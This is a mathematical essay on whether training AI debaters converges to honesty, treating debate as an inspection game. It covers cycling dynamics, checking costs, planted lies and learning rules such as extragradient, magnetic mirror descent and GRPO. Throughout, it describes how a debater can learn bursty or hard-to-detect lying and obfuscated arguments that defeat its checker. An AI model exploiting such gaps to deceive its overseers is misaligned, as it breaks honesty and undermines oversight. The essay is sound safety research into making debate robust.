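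This may seem too demanding, since a developer only needs $p=0$ and doesn't care which $q$ goes with it. With exact gradients, the honest equilibria do attract play as a group. But the theorem in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) is about sets made up of whole actions, which here means honesty together with every possible $q$. This set isn't closed under better replies, because lying wins when B accepts. Suppose the players use multiplicative weights in continuous time, which keeps $(1-p)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ constant. If $p$ starts near zero and $q$ at 0.1, $p$ climbs to 0.4 before it falls back. A debater can thus be almost perfectly honest, with no sign in its own behaviour that it is about to lie in 40% of its debates.

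Both limits hold when the players learn from noisy outcomes. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves that even players who see only the payoffs they receive are drawn to an equilibrium with high probability if and only if it is strict.

A dominant strategy doesn't solve the problem either. Checking is already weakly dominant in this game, since B never does worse by checking than by accepting. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* expects dominance to add stability, which is plausible while there are still lies to catch, because the checker doesn't have to adapt to each new liar. But if a dominant strategy only ties with the alternatives once the lies have stopped, training does nothing to maintain it.

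### When checking costs something

Checking is rarely free. It uses up statements that B could have spent on something else, and if the answer turns out to be true, B may look petty to the judge. Suppose that B pays A a cost $c$ for every check, which keeps the game zero-sum. A's payoff becomes

$$u(p,q)=p(1-2q)+cq,$$

and the slopes are $1-2q$ for A and $2p-c$ for B. If $c$ is between 0 and 2, the only equilibrium is

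$$p=\frac c2,\qquad q=\frac12.$$

Honesty is no longer an equilibrium, because if A were always honest, B would stop checking and A would then start lying. With $c=0.1$, A lies 5% of the time at equilibrium.

The checking game is a version of the inspection game. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced the inspection game in the early 1960s because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms control agreements. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyzes a general form whose only equilibrium is mixed, so some violations always occur. In the version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the equilibrium crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for detecting a crime. The same formula gives the rate of lying in the checking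 game, where the reward is the 2 that B gains by exposing a lie it would otherwise have accepted.

Under this formula, the crime rate doesn't depend on the punishment, and heavier fines only lead inspectors to check less often. Debate is different because it is zero-sum, so B gains whatever A loses when B exposes A's lie. If A loses 3 instead of 1 for an exposed lie, the equilibrium becomes $p=c/4$ and $q=\tfrac14$, so both lying and checking fall by half.

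If $c$ is above 2, B loses by checking even when A always lies. The only equilibrium is then that A always lies and B always accepts, and this equilibrium is strict, so it is the kind that learning finds. A debate could end up like this because of obfuscated arguments, which are dishonest arguments whose flaw the opponent cannot feasibly find. Buhl and colleagues explain that in classic protocols these arguments let a dishonest debater force a draw. Prover-estimator debate aims to make them a losing strategy. Convergence therefore matters only if the protocol keeps $c$ low enough for B to gain by checking when A lies.

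For smaller costs, gradient play circles the mixed equilibrium. Suppose $c=0.1$, A starts out honest and $q$ starts at 0.8. While A is honest, B gains by checking less, so $q$ falls at a rate of 0.1 and reaches one half after 3 units of time. A then begins to gain from lying. From there the players circle the equilibrium indefinitely at a radius of 0.05, with $p$ between 0 and 0.1 and $q$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

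Every starting point outside this circle leads to it, because a wider circle hits the boundary at $p=0$, after which $q$ falls to one half as before. Play that starts inside follows a smaller circle in continuous time, but with finite simultaneous steps it spirals outwards until it reaches the boundary. The cycle is therefore a spurious attractor that draws play from both sides. A lies 5% of the time on average over a full lap, as at equilibrium, but in the last iterate A may lie anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time.

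Forgetting has the same effect as a checking cost. If B's checking decays at a constant rate $\lambda$, its rate of change is $2p-\lambda$, which is the slope above with $\lambda$ in place of $c$. So even if $c=0$, forgetting can turn a game that converges into one that cycles. Lying persists because checking stops decaying only when there are enough lies to reward it.

An inspector can do better by committing to its strategy. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), if the inspector can commit to its equilibrium mix of inspections, the other side obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. For debate, the rules could impose a check in, say, 60% of training debates, instead of leaving the choice to B. A's slope would then be −0.2, and A would stop lying. But the rules can only fix how often B checks. If B has lost the ability to find flaws, a compulsory check won't expose any.

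### The same game inside a network

A neural debater's weights determine how likely it is to make each statement at each point in a debate, and therefore how likely it is to follow each complete plan of play. The expected payoff is linear in each debater's probabilities over plans. A debate between two networks with separate weights is therefore a hidden bilinear game, which Flokas and colleagues studied in 2019.

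Their theorem on periodic play requires an equilibrium in which both players mix, so it covers the checking game only when there is a cost. Suppose each debater has a single parameter and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. If $c=0.1$ and the players start with $p=0.01$ and $q=0.8$, the conserved quantity in the theorem implies that $p$ will swing between about 0.8% and 61%. Under projected gradient play, the same start leads to the small cycle in which A never lies more than 10% of the time. The payoffs are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the sigmoid. It is nearly flat when a probability is close to 0 or 1, which makes the players react late and overshoot. A still lies 5% of the time on average over a cycle, so its lies come in bursts separated by long, nearly honest stretches.

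The flatness also makes relearning slow. If B's chance of checking has fallen to one in a thousand and A lies all the time, a sigmoid B needs about 500 units of time to get back to $q=\tfrac12$, compared with a quarter of a unit under projected play. A network that has thoroughly lost a skill may therefore let its opponent lie for a long time before it relearns it.

These numbers are for a network with one parameter, and the theorems don't cover real debaters for at least one important reason. For games with more than two strategies, Flokas and colleagues assume that a separate group of parameters controls the probability of each strategy. In a language model, the same weights affect everything it writes, so an update to how it phrases an honest answer could also strengthen or weaken its ability to find flaws.

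Positive results for hidden games depend on curvature in the underlying game. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) avoids the cycles by requiring that game to be strictly convex for one player and strictly concave for the other. According to *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023), this was the first positive result on how such games evolve. A debate payoff is linear in each player's mixture, so it has no such curvature unless a developer adds some. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) calls for explicit conditions that would explain why large-scale training so often works, because assuming a convenient hidden structure isn't enough.

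### More realistic debates

**Checks that miss.** If a check exposes a lie only with probability $s$, A stops gaining from lying when $q$ exceeds $1/(2s)$, which is impossible if $s$ is below one half. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a protocol in which a single check can easily miss. In its example, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If the dispute continues through three such levels, his chance may be only one in 64. With the payoffs of the checking game, he would then have to repeat the debate 45 times before Alice could expect to lose by lying. The alternative is to change the payoffs so that she loses more from one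 exposed lie than she gains from 63 successful ones.

**A fallible judge.** Let $e$ be the probability that the judge believes a lie even after B has exposed it, and $h$ the probability that the judge sides with B against a true statement, in which case A loses 1. In the game without a cost, A's slope becomes $1-2(1-e)q+hq$ and B's becomes $2(1-e)p+h(1-p)$. When A is honest, B's slope is $h$ instead of zero, so B still gains by challenging A. If $2e+h<1$, it is a strict equilibrium for A to be honest and B to always challenge. A judge who makes a few mistakes can therefore make A's honesty more stable, but also rewards B for misleading objections.

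If $2e+h$ is above 1, A does better by lying no matter how often B checks. Irving and colleagues worry about a case like this, in which the judge already believes A's lie and no argument by B can change the judge's mind. The equilibrium itself is then dishonest, so better convergence would make things worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees can hold when the judge answers some questions incorrectly.

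**Lies of different sizes.** Real debaters can also exaggerate a little. Suppose a lie of size $z$ between 0 and 1 earns $z$ if it goes unnoticed, a check exposes it with probability $z$, and A loses 1 if it is exposed. A's expected payoff is then $z(1-q-qz)$. When B checks 80% of the time ($q=0.8$), which was more than enough to deter lying in the original game, any lie smaller than 0.25 is profitable. Honesty is A's best reply only if B always checks, so lying returns if B drifts even slightly. The lies are small at first. With $q=0.98$, the best lie has a size of about 0.01 and earns only about 0.0001.

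Irving and colleagues also point out that if the judge scores only who wins, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, for example by lying, just as a losing Go player might start a large fight. The checking game doesn't show this incentive because it gives every honest answer a payoff of zero. They suggest letting the judge award any score between −1 and 1, so that a gamble that worsens the average outcome also lowers the expected reward.

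**Many questions at once.** In the formal game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, each debater chooses one strategy for a whole distribution of questions, and the protocol succeeds if A answers almost all of them correctly at every equilibrium. If B needs different skills to check different topics, A can lie more often on rare topics. For a topic that makes up a share $w$ of training debates, B's checking changes at the rate $2wp-\lambda$, where $p$ is the probability that A lies, so it stops changing at $p=\lambda/(2w)$. With $\lambda=0.001$, A lies 0.1% of the time on a topic that fills half of all debates, and 5% of the time on one that fills 1% of them. If the same skill works on every topic, what B learns from common topics also limits A's lying on rare ones.

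Having many topics can also hide cycles from a developer. If the topics cycle out of step with each other, the overall rate of lying can stay close to its equilibrium value even though the topics on which A lies keep changing. The flat average would then look like convergence.

**Planting lies in training.** B loses its reward for checking because A stops lying completely, so an obvious remedy is to keep some lies in training. If the developer forces A to lie in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of debates and lets it choose in the rest, B's slope is $2\varepsilon-c$ when A is honest by choice. This is positive if $\varepsilon>c/2$, so with $c=0.1$ the developer would have to plant lies in more than 5% of debates. A would then lower its payoff by choosing to lie, and B would lower its payoff by not checking, which makes the honest equilibrium strict. Giannou and colleagues' theorem now favours debate,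 since it implies that players who start close enough will converge to honesty with high probability, even if they see only their own payoffs.

A pool of old opponents, some of which lie, has much the same effect without a fixed rate of lies. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy could also help, if that policy checks often. But B may learn to recognize planted lies. If they differ in style from the lies A would choose to tell, B can collect the full reward by checking only the planted ones, while its ability to catch A's own lies decays as before.

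## Learning rules that do converge, and what they cost

A developer could change the learning rule instead of planting lies to change the game. Several rules provably stop the cycling in games where each player's payoff is linear or concave in its own strategy. They require stored models, extra debates or slower learning, and some converge to a point slightly away from the equilibrium.

### Averaging past strategies

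Suppose the players hold strategies $(x_t,y_t)$ in rounds $1$ to $T$. Each player's regret is the amount by which the best fixed strategy would have beaten what it actually played:

$$R_y=\max_{y'}\sum_t f(x_t,y')-\sum_t f(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_x=\sum_t f(x_t,y_t)-\min_{x'}\sum_t f(x',y_t).$$

When we add these, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. If $f$ is linear in each player's strategy, then $\sum_t f(x_t,y')$ equals $T f(\bar x,y')$, where $\bar x$ is the average of the $x_t$, and the same goes for $\bar y$. So

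$$\text{gap}(\bar x,\bar y)=\frac{R_x+R_y}{T}.$$

If $f$ is only convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, the gap is at most the right-hand side. Average play therefore approaches equilibrium when both players use no-regret rules, whose regret grows more slowly than $T$.

For debaters, the payoff is linear in the probabilities of complete plans of play, but not in the network weights. Suppose debater A has one parameter, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of lying, and a developer has saved two versions. The version with parameter −10 almost never lies, and the version with parameter 2 lies in 88% of debates. The average strategy picks one of them at random for each question, so it lies 44% of the time. Averaging the parameters instead gives −4, and a model with that parameter lies only 1.8% of the time. The regret bound does not apply to this averaged model, even though it looks much more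 honest than the average strategy.

Averaging weights can fail worse in larger networks. Two networks can both compute $|z|$ as $\max(0,z)+\max(0,-z)$ with their two hidden units in opposite order. Their input weights average to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every $z$. Averaging is more reasonable when the saved versions are close enough that the network's behaviour changes almost linearly between them, but versions from different parts of a cycle may not be that close.

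The number of rounds can also be a problem. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether players can keep their regret low when the $N$ possible actions are far too many to list. They assume an oracle that finds the best response to everything the opponent has played so far, which is roughly what one hopes a capable model can do. An earlier lower bound shows that this isn't enough, since an efficient algorithm with such an oracle may still have regret of order $\sqrt N$.

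Matching pennies shows why exact best responses can go wrong. If the player who wants to match always shows the side its opponent has shown more often, an opponent who knows this can show the other side and win every round. Always showing heads would have let the matching player roughly break even. If the player adds random bonuses to the totals before choosing, the opponent can no longer predict its move. This rule, called follow-the-perturbed-leader, has expected regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

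With payoffs between 0 and 1 and the constant ignored, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about $400\ln N$ rounds. Because this grows only with the logarithm of $N$, the $10^{470}$ possible statements of 100 tokens require about 430,000 rounds. But each round needs a call to an oracle that finds the best of all those statements after adding a separate random bonus to each. For a language model, even a rough version of that call might require its own training run. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that controls a stronger kind of regret, which matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum. That algorithm makes more than $T$ oracle calls in every round.

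The claim that low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium in debate holds for each player's average strategy taken separately, but not for the record of joint play. For example, two players who always show the same move as each other, and rotate evenly through rock, paper and scissors, have no regret, but anyone who knew which round it was could beat them. The difference doesn't matter if users need only the answering debater and sample from its average strategy.

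The paper's experiment is further from the theory. In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers had GPT-3.5 play both debaters and the judge on 100 questions about passages that only the debaters could read. They compared ordinary debates with three noisy kinds, in which the debaters sampled their statements more randomly, saw a noisy version of the judge's probabilities, or both. With both kinds of noise, the judge chose the correct answer significantly more often than in ordinary debates ($p=0.045$, one-tailed). This is weak evidence that noise helps, because they tried three variants, and it isn't evidence about convergence, because the experiment didn't update the models' weights. Hazan (2023), a co-author, presented this work in the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* and said that the algorithm itself "is not yet practical".

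### Looking a step ahead

Extragradient removes the need for an average. Its trial step and the real move that follows are

$$\hat x=x_t-\eta\nabla_xf(x_t,y_t),\qquad \hat y=y_t+\eta\nabla_yf(x_t,y_t),$$

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\nabla_xf(\hat x,\hat y),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\nabla_yf(\hat x,\hat y).$$

In the game $xy$, the real move becomes

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)y_t+\eta x_t,$$

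so each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

$$(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2=1-\eta^2+\eta^4.$$

This is below one for any step size below one. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance falls to about 0.61 times its starting value after 100 steps, whereas under plain GDA it grows. The trial step helps because the trial point is slightly further round the circle, so the slope there points inwards as well as along the tangent at the current point.

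Optimistic GDA needs only one new gradient per step, and it also brings the players to about 0.61 of their starting distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps. Zhang (2026) notes in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that, with full gradients, both kinds of rule converge in matrix games and related saddle-point problems.

Convergence can be very slow when parts of the game interact weakly. If the payoff is $\sigma xy$, the factor becomes $1-\eta^2\sigma^2+\eta^4\sigma^4$. Suppose a debate game contains many topics, each with its own variables, and one topic comes up a hundredth as often as the most common one. Its $\sigma$ is then a hundredth as large, but the step size must still be safe for the common topic. If $\eta\sigma=0.7$ for the common topic, getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes 16 steps on that topic and about 94,000 on the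 rare one.

Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose the players estimate each gradient from a sample of debates, with independent errors whose average squared length is $v$. In the game $xy$, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium then settles at

$$v\,\frac{1+\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}.$$

For small steps this is about $v$. Smaller steps don't help, because they weaken the inward pull and the effect of the noise in the same proportion. The players would have to reduce $v$ itself by sampling more debates for each update, on top of the second batch that extragradient already needs for its trial point. If each player had a small penalty for large numbers, though, the remaining error would shrink with the step size.

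Neither rule fixes the failures that arise without convexity. In the game $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+4xy$, both extragradient and optimistic GDA converge to the spurious point at the origin. Extragradient does so for any step size below about 0.26, because the players' motion near the origin is a pure rotation and extragradient damps any such rotation. The cycles that Hsieh et al. and Letcher constructed also persist under both rules when the steps are small enough.

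### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Another way to stop cycling is to penalize each player for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which gives the payoff the curvature that $xy$ lacks. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call their version magnetic mirror descent. Let $q_t(a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy, and let $\rho$ be the reference policy. The player's next policy is

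$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\; \sum_a\pi(a)q_t(a)-\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty with strength $\alpha$ pulls the policy towards the reference, and the last term limits how far it moves in one step. For a finite set of actions, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)},$$

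which is multiplicative weights if $\alpha=0$.

In a zero-sum game with a table of payoffs, let $L$ be the largest payoff in absolute value. If $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$ and both players use this rule with exact payoffs, they converge to the equilibrium of the game with the penalties included, and the KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\alpha$ per step. This guarantee covers the last iterate and holds from any starting point that gives every action some probability. However, the equilibrium they reach usually isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

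The checking game without a cost shows how much this matters. Suppose the reference policies come from a base model that lies 20% of the time as A and checks 50% of the time as B. At the penalized equilibrium, the probabilities $p$ of lying and $q$ of checking satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}+\frac{1-2q}{\alpha},\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{2p}{\alpha}.$$

The table below shows the results for three penalty strengths. The last column is the number of steps within which the theorem guarantees that the divergence falls by a factor of 100, using the largest step size it allows.

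| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | A lies | B checks | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4% | 58.6% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 61.7% | 463 |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 53.0% | about 46,000 |

With a weaker penalty, A lies less but training takes longer to converge. The result also depends on how often the base model, which serves as the reference, checks. If it checks only 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.1 leaves A lying in about 12% of debates instead of 2.4%, because A must lie more often before checking is worth the penalty for B. A developer who knows little about how often the base model checks therefore can't predict from the penalty strength how often A will lie.

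For games with several turns, the theorem requires each player's policy to be represented in a particular way over whole sequences of moves, but ordinary reinforcement learning updates the policy separately at each decision point. In experiments on small games, Sokota and colleagues found that their rule also converged with these separate updates, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. In simplified poker and similar games, the rule was competitive with counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving such games. With neural networks, it lowered an estimate of exploitability in 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, board games in which players can't see each other's moves.

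The players can get from the penalized equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium by weakening the penalty over time or moving the reference. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning games with hidden information, reports no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with either change.

A related method, R-NaD, puts the penalty into the reward and periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy. DeepMind used it in DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego. Suppose the players in the checking game solve the penalized game with $\alpha=1$, take the solution as their new reference, and repeat. A's lying falls from 17% in the first round to 4% in the fifth and 0.3% in the tenth, while B's checking rises to about 76%. The penalty doesn't hold the players away from equilibrium, because it disappears once the policy and its reference agree.

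But a moving reference offers little protection against slow forgetting. If B gradually loses its ability to check while A is honest, each new reference copied from B has lost some of that ability too. A fixed reference that is a strong checker would keep pulling B back toward checking well.

Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, compares such methods with one that uses a running average of the player's own past policies as the reference. In a game with a payoff table, each player takes an optimistic multiplicative-weights step to $x_{t+1/2}$ and then moves part of the way towards its average:

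$$x_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,x_{t+1/2}+\beta\,\bar x_t.$$

Savcı proves that the last iterate converges if it starts near an equilibrium in which the players use every action and the steps are small enough. Savcı conjectures, but does not prove, that it converges from any starting point when $\beta$ is small. With a larger $\beta$, players in some larger games got stuck at an exploitability of about 0.1 when their current and average policies agreed too early.

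With neural networks, GARIP's advantage over R-NaD comes mostly from the choice of settings. Savcı trained both on the Coin Game, a simple two-player game, and counted a run as collapsed if a freshly trained opponent could exploit the final policy for a positive return. With references that were on average about 100 updates old, GARIP collapsed in 0 of 40 runs and R-NaD in 10 of 40. R-NaD replaced its reference every 200 updates, and the older the reference got, the harder it pulled the policy towards outdated behaviour. When Savcı replaced it every 100 updates instead, R-NaD didn't collapse either. Across all the settings tested, GARIP collapsed in 25.4% of runs and R-NaD in 31.9%, which are statistically indistinguishable.

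The board-game results are more useful for deciding whether debate needs a penalty. In Connect Four, a new opponent trained to exploit the final policy won 79% of games against plain self-play, but only 43% against GARIP and 44% against R-NaD. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, it won only 25% against plain self-play, compared with 43% against GARIP and 52% against R-NaD. Plain self-play was already improving steadily in Animal Shogi, so the penalty only made the final policy easier to exploit. These results come from a single-author preprint on small games, which tests R-NaD without the full schedule used in DeepNash, but the pattern makes sense. A developer should check whether debaters cycle before adding a penalty.

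### Letting one player learn faster

The rules so far mainly address cycling. Timescale separation can remove spurious attractors. In the game $1.5x^2+2xy+0.5y^2$, plain GDA converges to the origin although the maximizer would gain by leaving. If the maximizer's steps are $\tau$ times as large as the minimizer's, continuous-time play follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-3&-2\\2\tau&\tau\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}.$$

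The determinant is $\tau$, which is always positive, so the origin attracts when the trace, $\tau-3$, is negative and repels when it is positive. If the maximizer learns more than three times as fast as the minimizer, it moves away from the origin too quickly for the minimizer's response to bring it back.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves a general version. It uses the earlier second-order test for a local minimax point and assumes that neither $Q=-\nabla^2_{yy}f$ nor the test's other matrix has a zero eigenvalue. A stationary point that passes the test attracts GDA at every ratio above some finite $\tau^*$. If a point attracts GDA at equal speeds but fails the test, it stops attracting GDA above some finite ratio. In the paper's four-variable example of such a point, a ratio of 2 is enough to stop the attraction.

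Earlier work had shown this only in the limit where one player learns infinitely faster, so the finite ratio makes the result usable. In both cases, the intuition is that a fast maximizer stays close to its best local reply, so the slow minimizer in effect descends the payoff it would get after that reply. The result also holds with noisy gradients if the noise has zero mean and limited variance and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

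To apply it, though, a developer needs to know the ratio. Fiez and Ratliff's formula for $\tau^*$ requires the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which nobody has before training ends and which would be enormous in number for a language model. Guessing too high slows training. Stability limits the faster player's step size, so a ratio of 100 forces the slower player to take steps a hundred times smaller. Fiez and Ratliff also warn that progress can stall when one player settles too quickly compared with the other, as when a GAN's discriminator becomes too good to give the generator useful gradients. A debater that lost every debate, whatever it said, would also get no useful gradients.

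The guarantee is also local, meaning it holds only if players start close enough to the equilibrium, and that region may be tiny. Players who start outside it can still end up in cycles elsewhere in the game.

For debate, the largest gap is that different learning speeds don't stop rotation when the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. The theorem excludes this case because $Q=0$. When the payoff is $xy$, a faster maximizer turns the players' circular path into an ellipse, which they go around more quickly. In the checking game with a cost of 0.1, A's lying rate keeps swinging between 0% and 10% whichever debater learns faster, unless B learns more than 100 times as fast as A. The swings then get smaller, but A still lies 5% of the time on average. So in prover-estimator debate, training the estimator for several updates per prover update would not stop this kind of cycle without some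 other source of curvature.

### Pools of past opponents

Irving and colleagues suggested opponent pools as the remedy. These are close to an old rule called fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of its opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies then converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Her proof requires exact best responses and doesn't show that the last iterate converges.

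In the checking game with a cost of 0.1, B gains by checking as long as more than 5% of the opponents in its pool lie. Suppose A lied throughout the first 1,000 saved versions and has been honest since. If B samples evenly from the whole pool, it no longer gains by checking after 19,000 honest versions. A pool can delay the return of lying for a long time but not prevent it. Keeping a fixed share of liars in the pool would amount to planting lies.

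The evidence from trained networks is mixed. When Savcı trained players against an average of past opponents with no other penalty, opponents trained to exploit them won 86% of games in both Connect Four and Othello. Against players trained by plain self-play, such opponents won 79% of games in Connect Four and 94% in Othello. An average opponent isn't quite the same as a pool of saved models, so these results are only a rough guide to how pools would perform.

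### Learning from payoffs alone

Most of these guarantees assume that players know the expected payoff of every action against the current opponent, but debaters see only the verdict on what they actually said. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback.

Bounds on the last iterate under bandit feedback have improved quickly. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, traces the progress for games where neither player sees what the opponent did. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the number of actions, the best upper bound on the duality gap after $t$ rounds fell from $t^{-1/8}$ in 2023 to $t^{-1/5}$ in 2025 and $t^{-1/4}$ in 2026. If constants are ignored too, the 2023 bound would guarantee a gap of 0.1 after 100 million rounds, the 2025 bound after 100,000 and the 2026 bound after 10,000.

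Debaters can read each other's statements, so the relevant case is the one where players also see their opponent's action. For this case, Zhang's matrix-game paper gives an algorithm whose gap is, with high probability, at most about

$$\sqrt{d/t}$$

at every round, up to logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. If the opponent's action makes no difference to the payoff, the player simply has to find the best of $d$ options, and it can't rule out an option without trying it. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds in the worst case.

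This is easy with two actions, as in the checking game, but infeasible with $10^{470}$ possible statements. Follow-the-perturbed-leader avoided this problem only by leaving the search over statements to an oracle. Real debaters can learn from far fewer debates because a network that learns to refute one lie also gets better at refuting similar ones, but the bounds don't account for this.

The algorithm also runs into the earlier difficulty with averaging strategies. It updates a hidden pair of strategies and plays weighted averages of that pair's iterates, so the last iterate it plays is already the average. Averaging is easy when a strategy is a list of $d$ probabilities, but not when it is represented by the weights of a network.

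Debates have turns, so the closer model is a Markov game, where each action earns a reward and leads to a new state. In Zhang's Markov-game paper, each player learns from its own payoffs and the states it visits, without seeing the opponent's actions. The gap shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$, while the best earlier rate for the same setting was slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. The method penalizes very small probabilities and relaxes the penalty only as fast as the players' estimates of future payoffs improve.

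It also assumes that the players can expect to get from any state to any other within some fixed number of rounds, whatever policies they use. In a debate, the state is the exchange so far. Two honest debaters never reach an exchange that contains a lie, so the assumption fails for the states in which B would need to practise its refutations.

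## How language-model debaters are updated, and where the theorems stop applying

Most convergence theorems assume separate players who know exactly how their payoffs change with their strategies. Language-model debaters learn from samples, and a single model usually plays both sides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a training step from a real run, in which Alice answers a maths question, Bob criticises her answer, and a weaker model judges. The run used a proprietary reinforcement-learning algorithm, so we have to rely on published methods to describe the update.

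### Sampling debates and collecting verdicts

For each debate, the training program picks one turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, and samples several responses from that point. It therefore compares different answers by Alice to the same question in about half of each batch, and different critiques by Bob of the same answer in the other half.

With this kind of bandit feedback, training easily misses rare responses. If Bob uses some line of attack in one critique out of 1,000, a set of eight critiques contains it less than 1% of the time. As in the checking game, he also practises exposing lies only when Alice tells them.

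The program then asks the judge for eight independent votes. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is $1-r$. If the judge sides with Alice 75% of the time, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.43 for a single vote. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

Rewards that add up to one give the same gradients as rewards that add up to zero. But the program also penalizes critiques that exceed a word limit and responses in the wrong format, and the other debater doesn't gain what the penalized one loses. The game is therefore only approximately zero-sum, because some of Alice's answers may lead Bob to write longer critiques than others. If Bob's penalty depended only on his own strategy, adding it to Alice's reward wouldn't change her gradient. The approximation should be good once both debaters keep to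 the rules.

### Turning verdicts into a gradient

A policy-gradient method raises the probability of responses that earned a high reward. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R(y)]=\mathbb E\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of response $y$, and $R(y)$ is its reward. The baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on $y$, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero. The difference $R(y)-b$ is called the advantage. So the program doesn't have the exact gradient that many theorems require, but its estimate is right on average.

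*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. It used a separate baseline for each role in each game, since one role may win more often than the other. Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. Both versions have the same expected gradient, so a theorem about exact gradients can't explain why one run worked and the other collapsed.

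Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt. If $G$ responses earn $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ can move the equilibrium of a debate. In the checking game, if checking lowers B's payoff by 0.1, A lies 5% of the time at equilibrium. When A has lied, B gets 1.9 more by checking than by accepting, and when A has been honest, B gets 0.1 less. At equilibrium, the rare large gains balance the frequent small losses. Now suppose that each group contains many of B's replies to one fixed answer, and that verdicts have no noise. Because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their own spread, a loss of 0.1 counts as much as a gain of 1.9. B's updates toward and away from checking then balance only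 when A lies half the time.

Noise in the verdicts reduces this effect because it contributes to $\sigma$ in both kinds of group. If we rescale the payoffs to between 0 and 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the balance point is at about 15% lying, still three times the true equilibrium rate. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting a baseline without dividing by the spread.

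### Clipping, the KL penalty and momentum

The program now adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac1G\sum_i\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the response's new probability divided by its probability when the program sampled it. Programs usually compute this ratio for each token separately. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a good response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

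Many theorems require small steps, which clipping only partly ensures. It has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every ratio is still one, and after that it removes the incentive for larger changes but doesn't prevent them. Even when clipping keeps the steps small, it only slows the outward spiral in games like $xy$. The KL penalty helps convergence more, but it also moves the equilibrium.

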